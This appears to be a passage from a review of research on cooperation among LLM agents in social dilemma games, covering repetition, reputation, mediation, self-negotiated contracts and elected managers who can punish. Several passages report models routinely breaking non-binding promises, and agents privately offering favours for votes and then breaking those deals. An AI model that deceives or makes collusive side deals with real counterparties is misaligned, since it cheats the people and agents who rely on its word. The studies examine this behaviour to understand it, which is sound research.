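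A contract can also move money between the players, so an agent that agrees to bad terms can do poorly even when the contract is enforced and the group's average is high. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get from universal cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. The margin of error is 0.62 points, so a few bad contracts could account for the shortfall. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

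### When partners keep changing

Cooperation fell sharply when agents met new partners each round, although in theory a good record should have been worth protecting. Agents punished partners that had defected in the previous round by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so an agent gained little by building a good record.

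The simple record listed a partner's own recent actions and results. The extended record also showed whom the partner had faced and how those agents had behaved before. The models did worse with the extended record, although in theory it should help because it lets an agent excuse a justified refusal. Most of the drop comes from the trust game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with only two rounds of history, the models did slightly better with the extended record (1.54 points against 1.49). The extended record was a long list of nested histories, so the models may have had trouble reading it.

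ALIGN's gossiping agents cooperated far more than this. One possible reason is that helping in that game gives the recipient five times what the donor gives up, while cooperating in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma gives the other player only twice what the cooperator gives up. But CoopEval's agents don't seem to have been weighing immediate losses against future benefits. With the simple record, their average payoff fell from 1.54 when the chance of another round was 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9, even though a higher chance of another round should have made them more cooperative.

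### What selection does

Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They started with equal shares of the six models and updated each model's share $x_i$ a thousand times:

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's average payoff against the current mix. If two models have equal shares and earn 2 and 1, the first model's share rises from 50% to 52.5% in one step.

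Without a mechanism, selection removed the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o, and pushed payoffs even closer to the level of universal defection. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised the average payoff almost to the level of full cooperation. The mix of models changed because those that earned less lost share, not because any model learned. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner and finished second-worst, because the population it had been doing well against had changed.

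After selection, repetition does practically as well as contracts and needs no enforcer. Contracts therefore seem to help mostly in dealing with weak or erratic counterparts, which matters to an agent that can't choose whom it meets. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the same test for reputation, because its payoffs depend on a whole changing group rather than on fixed match-ups.

### The reasons models gave

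GPT-5.2 sorted the agents' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. Under every mechanism, agents most often cited maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy, meaning a best response to rational opponents. They often cited trust and influence over the other player under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever under mediation and contracts. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions in 58% of their reasoning.

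This fits the idea that an agent with an enforcer can worry less about how its counterpart will react. But the comparison is a little unfair, because for mediation and contracts GPT-5.2 read only the reasoning behind the final move, when the agents already knew the terms. They may have thought harder about each other earlier, while proposing and voting.

Some agents understood the terms but didn't act on them. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating to the mediator was its best option, then chose at random between delegating and acting alone in order to stay unpredictable. This is another gap between belief and action, and it helps explain why mediation did worse than contracts before selection.

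The agents usually designed sound contracts. Under 94% of public goods contracts and 81% of prisoner's dilemma contracts, cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder. For most models, only 50% to 67% of trust game contracts made cooperation stable, compared with 83% for Claude.

Contracts were also less useful when the problem was coordination. In the stag hunt, neither player gains by cheating a cooperator, so each does best by cooperating if it expects the other to. Mutual cooperation earns each player 5 points. Agents averaged 4.96 with a simple reputation record but only 4.33 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did worst, perhaps because a payment scheme complicated a game in which players only needed reassurance that the other would cooperate.

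### Contracts that agents write themselves

CoopEval's contracts only set a payment for each action. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) gives agents more to negotiate. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two players cross a board of 16 coloured tiles and give up a chip of the matching colour for each tile they enter. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

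Without a contract, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, but it decides whether to keep the promise only when the other player reaches the tile. A contract comes on top of this system. Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds:

- In a code contract for tiles, a judge model turns the agreement into a list of tiles and chips. Software then transfers the chips automatically, and a player that can't pay gets a score of zero.
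- In a plain-language contract for tiles, the judge rereads the whole negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- In a code contract for points, each player agrees to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal.

Six models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B) each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. The prompt described each model as a selfish agent that cares only about its own score. The table gives joint reward as a fraction of the most the two players could earn together.

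| | Joint reward | Both reached the goal | Non-binding promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 60% | 32% |
| Code contract for tiles | 0.89 | 79% | 29% |
| Plain-language contract for tiles | 0.75 | 57% | 33% |
| Code contract for points | 0.78 | 62% | 30% |

Under the code contract for tiles, the agents broke their non-binding promises at about the same rate as before, but they made 38% fewer of them because the software handled the important transfers.

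Without a contract, the share of promises that models broke ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The contract helped Qwen3-30B most, raising its joint reward from 0.52 to 0.82. Models that kept more of their promises didn't always have a higher joint reward. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 broke 23% of its promises and had a joint reward of 0.72, while Llama 4 Scout broke 53% and had a joint reward of 0.84.

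The clearest evidence that a contract can replace trust comes from games between different models, on boards where each player needs the other's chips. When Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 and averaged 3.2. With the code contract for tiles, Qwen averaged 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5.

GPT-4.1 had less to gain from a contract with Haiku 4.5, because Haiku kept every promise it made. When Haiku moved first, GPT-4.1 averaged 70.5 points without a contract and 59.0 with the code contract for tiles. Each average comes from only 20 games, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

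### Why plain language did worse

On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the code contract for tiles, 61% with no contract and 46% with the plain-language contract. The judge probably wasn't the main cause of the plain-language contract's low rate. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, and in each it confused one tile with another nearby. That check doesn't cover moves the judge wrongly refused, but players used about as many covered tiles with either kind of contract, so wrongful refusals can't have been very common.

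Each player needed two chips from the other, four in total, but the average contract, whether in plain language or code, covered only about 2.6 tiles. Players had to arrange the rest by promise. Those with a plain-language contract proposed 1.4 such deals per game, compared with 3.0 for those with a code contract. When they declined a deal, they cited the contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with code. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the plain-language contract led agents to rely on it too much. The code version may also have made the gaps easier to see, since it listed every covered tile.

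### When one side needs no help

On half of the boards, the red player could reach the goal alone, while the blue player needed at least one red chip. Without a contract, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they hadn't interacted.

A contract can leave both players better off. Red can finish alone with 70 points, and it loses 5 by giving Blue one chip. If Blue promises to cover one of Red's moves in return, Red only breaks even, so Red needs Blue to cover two. Red then ends with 75 points and Blue with 65 instead of nothing. But Red can use this deal only if it finds an equally short route that crosses two blue tiles, so it has to plan its route and the contract together.

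The agents rarely managed this. In 49% of code contracts for tiles on these boards, each player covered the same number of tiles for the other, which gave Red no reason to take part. The contracts raised Blue's average score by 68%, while Red's didn't change significantly. Red, the stronger side, helped Blue without getting much back, as the sellers did in the car negotiations.

Points are easier to bargain over, because Blue can give Red some in return for help. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first demanded all 20 points Blue would earn for reaching the goal, then settled for 18. But on only 10% of these boards did both players score higher than they had playing alone.

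A separate test with GPT-4.1 shows that an agent still benefits from understanding its counterpart when the contract is binding. Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when it could see Blue's position, chips and best route, compared with 5.1 when neither agent could see the other's. A binding contract makes it less important to know whether a counterpart will keep a promise, but the agent still has to know what the counterpart needs to negotiate good terms.

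### Managers with the power to punish

A group can also appoint one of its members as the enforcer, or manager. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round, and every token in the pot returns 0.32 to each agent. Only the manager sees who contributed what. It can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from an agent, and each token spent on rewards gives an agent 3.

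An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, so the manager has to spend 5 tokens to make that unprofitable. The manager's punishment budget can deter two such free-riders in the same round, but not three. These tokens come out of the manager's own payoff, but if 5 tokens of punishment persuade a free-rider to contribute everything in the next round, the manager gets 6.4 back. The manager also can't wait for someone else to punish free-riders.

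Seyedin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026 and published the results in August. They count an agent as cooperating if it contributes any amount. By that measure, Grok cooperated in 16% of cases without a manager and in every case with one, and they conclude that enforcement gets defectors to cooperate.

But the agents with a manager could also message each other, unlike the agents in the 16% condition. In another experiment, Grok agents with messages and no manager cooperated 95% of the time, so most of the improvement could have come from the messages. Qwen agents cooperated 62% of the time with messages alone and 56% to 76% of the time with both messages and a manager.

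These results also vary a lot between experiments. In the two experiments that included groups with neither messages nor a manager, Gemini cooperated in 96% and 55.5% of cases, and DeepSeek in 64% and 97%, respectively.

Groups that mixed five of the six models give a better comparison, because their members could always talk to each other. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the five mixes that included Qwen fell to between 80.5% and 90%, while the mix without Qwen stayed at 99.5%. In unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two models were contributing almost nothing by the last round. The manager seems to have helped these groups, though each unmanaged mix played only two games.

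It is unclear how much punishing the managers did. When Seyedin and colleagues had one model manage four workers running another model, Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time whether the manager was Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. Their table lists no punishments or rewards in any of these games, but it also reports group gains of up to 1,520 tokens. Full contributions from everyone would have created only 1,200, so some managers must have given rewards. If the managers never punished anyone, the workers may have cooperated because they expected punishment or because the prompt mentioned a manager.

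### Promises under a manager

Qwen contributed more with a manager, but its promises remained unreliable. Seyedin and colleagues counted a promise as broken if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%. By this measure, Qwen broke 13% to 33% of its promises with a manager, compared with 20% with messages and no manager.

When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When punished agents weren't told who had punished them, their rates of broken promises rose to 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3%, respectively. Qwen's rate was about 21% in both conditions. The increases for the other three are small, and the study reports no margins of error. The agents could also have guessed who had punished them, since only the manager had the power to do so.

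No one enforced the manager's own promises. When the job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, agents competed for it by privately offering favours in return for votes. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began making them too, while GPT-4o never did. Seyedin and colleagues found that both sides kept only 18% of the deals they could trace. The voter broke 39% and the manager 33%. Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups that used a single model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48.

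Seyedin and colleagues also conclude that agents' beliefs about each other don't affect their behaviour. They told agents that the others were human, AI, a mixture or unknown, and cooperation hardly changed except in Qwen groups, where it ranged from 88.5% to 96.5%. But the groups already had an elected manager and could talk, so most were cooperating nearly all the time and had little room to change. The test also covers only beliefs about whether the others are human or AI, and an agent's beliefs about whether the others will contribute, or whether the manager will punish it, could matter much more.

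### Enforcers outside the laboratory

In CoopEval and CT-Bench, the software records every action and collects every payment, so $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0 for contracts in code. A judge in a commercial dispute would be less accurate. If a delay caused by a port strike can look like a supplier's negligence, the judge might charge 70% of the suppliers that cheated and 30% of those that didn't. A penalty of 2 then reduces the gain from defecting by only 0.8 on average, which doesn't remove it. A penalty of 3 would, but honest suppliers would then lose more when the judge got it wrong.

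CT-Bench's judge made few known errors, but it only had to match a move to a tile that the players had named. Deciding whether a delivery of parts was "high-grade" would be harder, especially if the parties had never defined the term. The agents in ContractSim left out optional clauses on late or missing deliveries, so a judge would have had little contract text on which to base a ruling. Wyse and colleagues expect precise code contracts to work less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

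An enforcer also has to know which agent to penalize. Wyse and colleagues argue that AI agents need contracts partly because operators can start and stop them at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. This also makes it harder to collect a penalty, because the agent may have disappeared. If each player deposits 2 points with the third party before the game, a defector loses them whatever name it uses next. The players then have to trust the third party to keep their deposits safe as well as to judge fairly.

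Enforcement is also free and automatic in these two benchmarks. Elsewhere, a cheated buyer may have to bring a claim and pay for it. In the example at the start of this section, the cheated player recovers 2 points, so it would lose by claiming if the claim cost more than 2 points. The contract would then deter a player from defecting only if that player expected its counterpart to claim at a loss, so the counterpart's temper would matter again.
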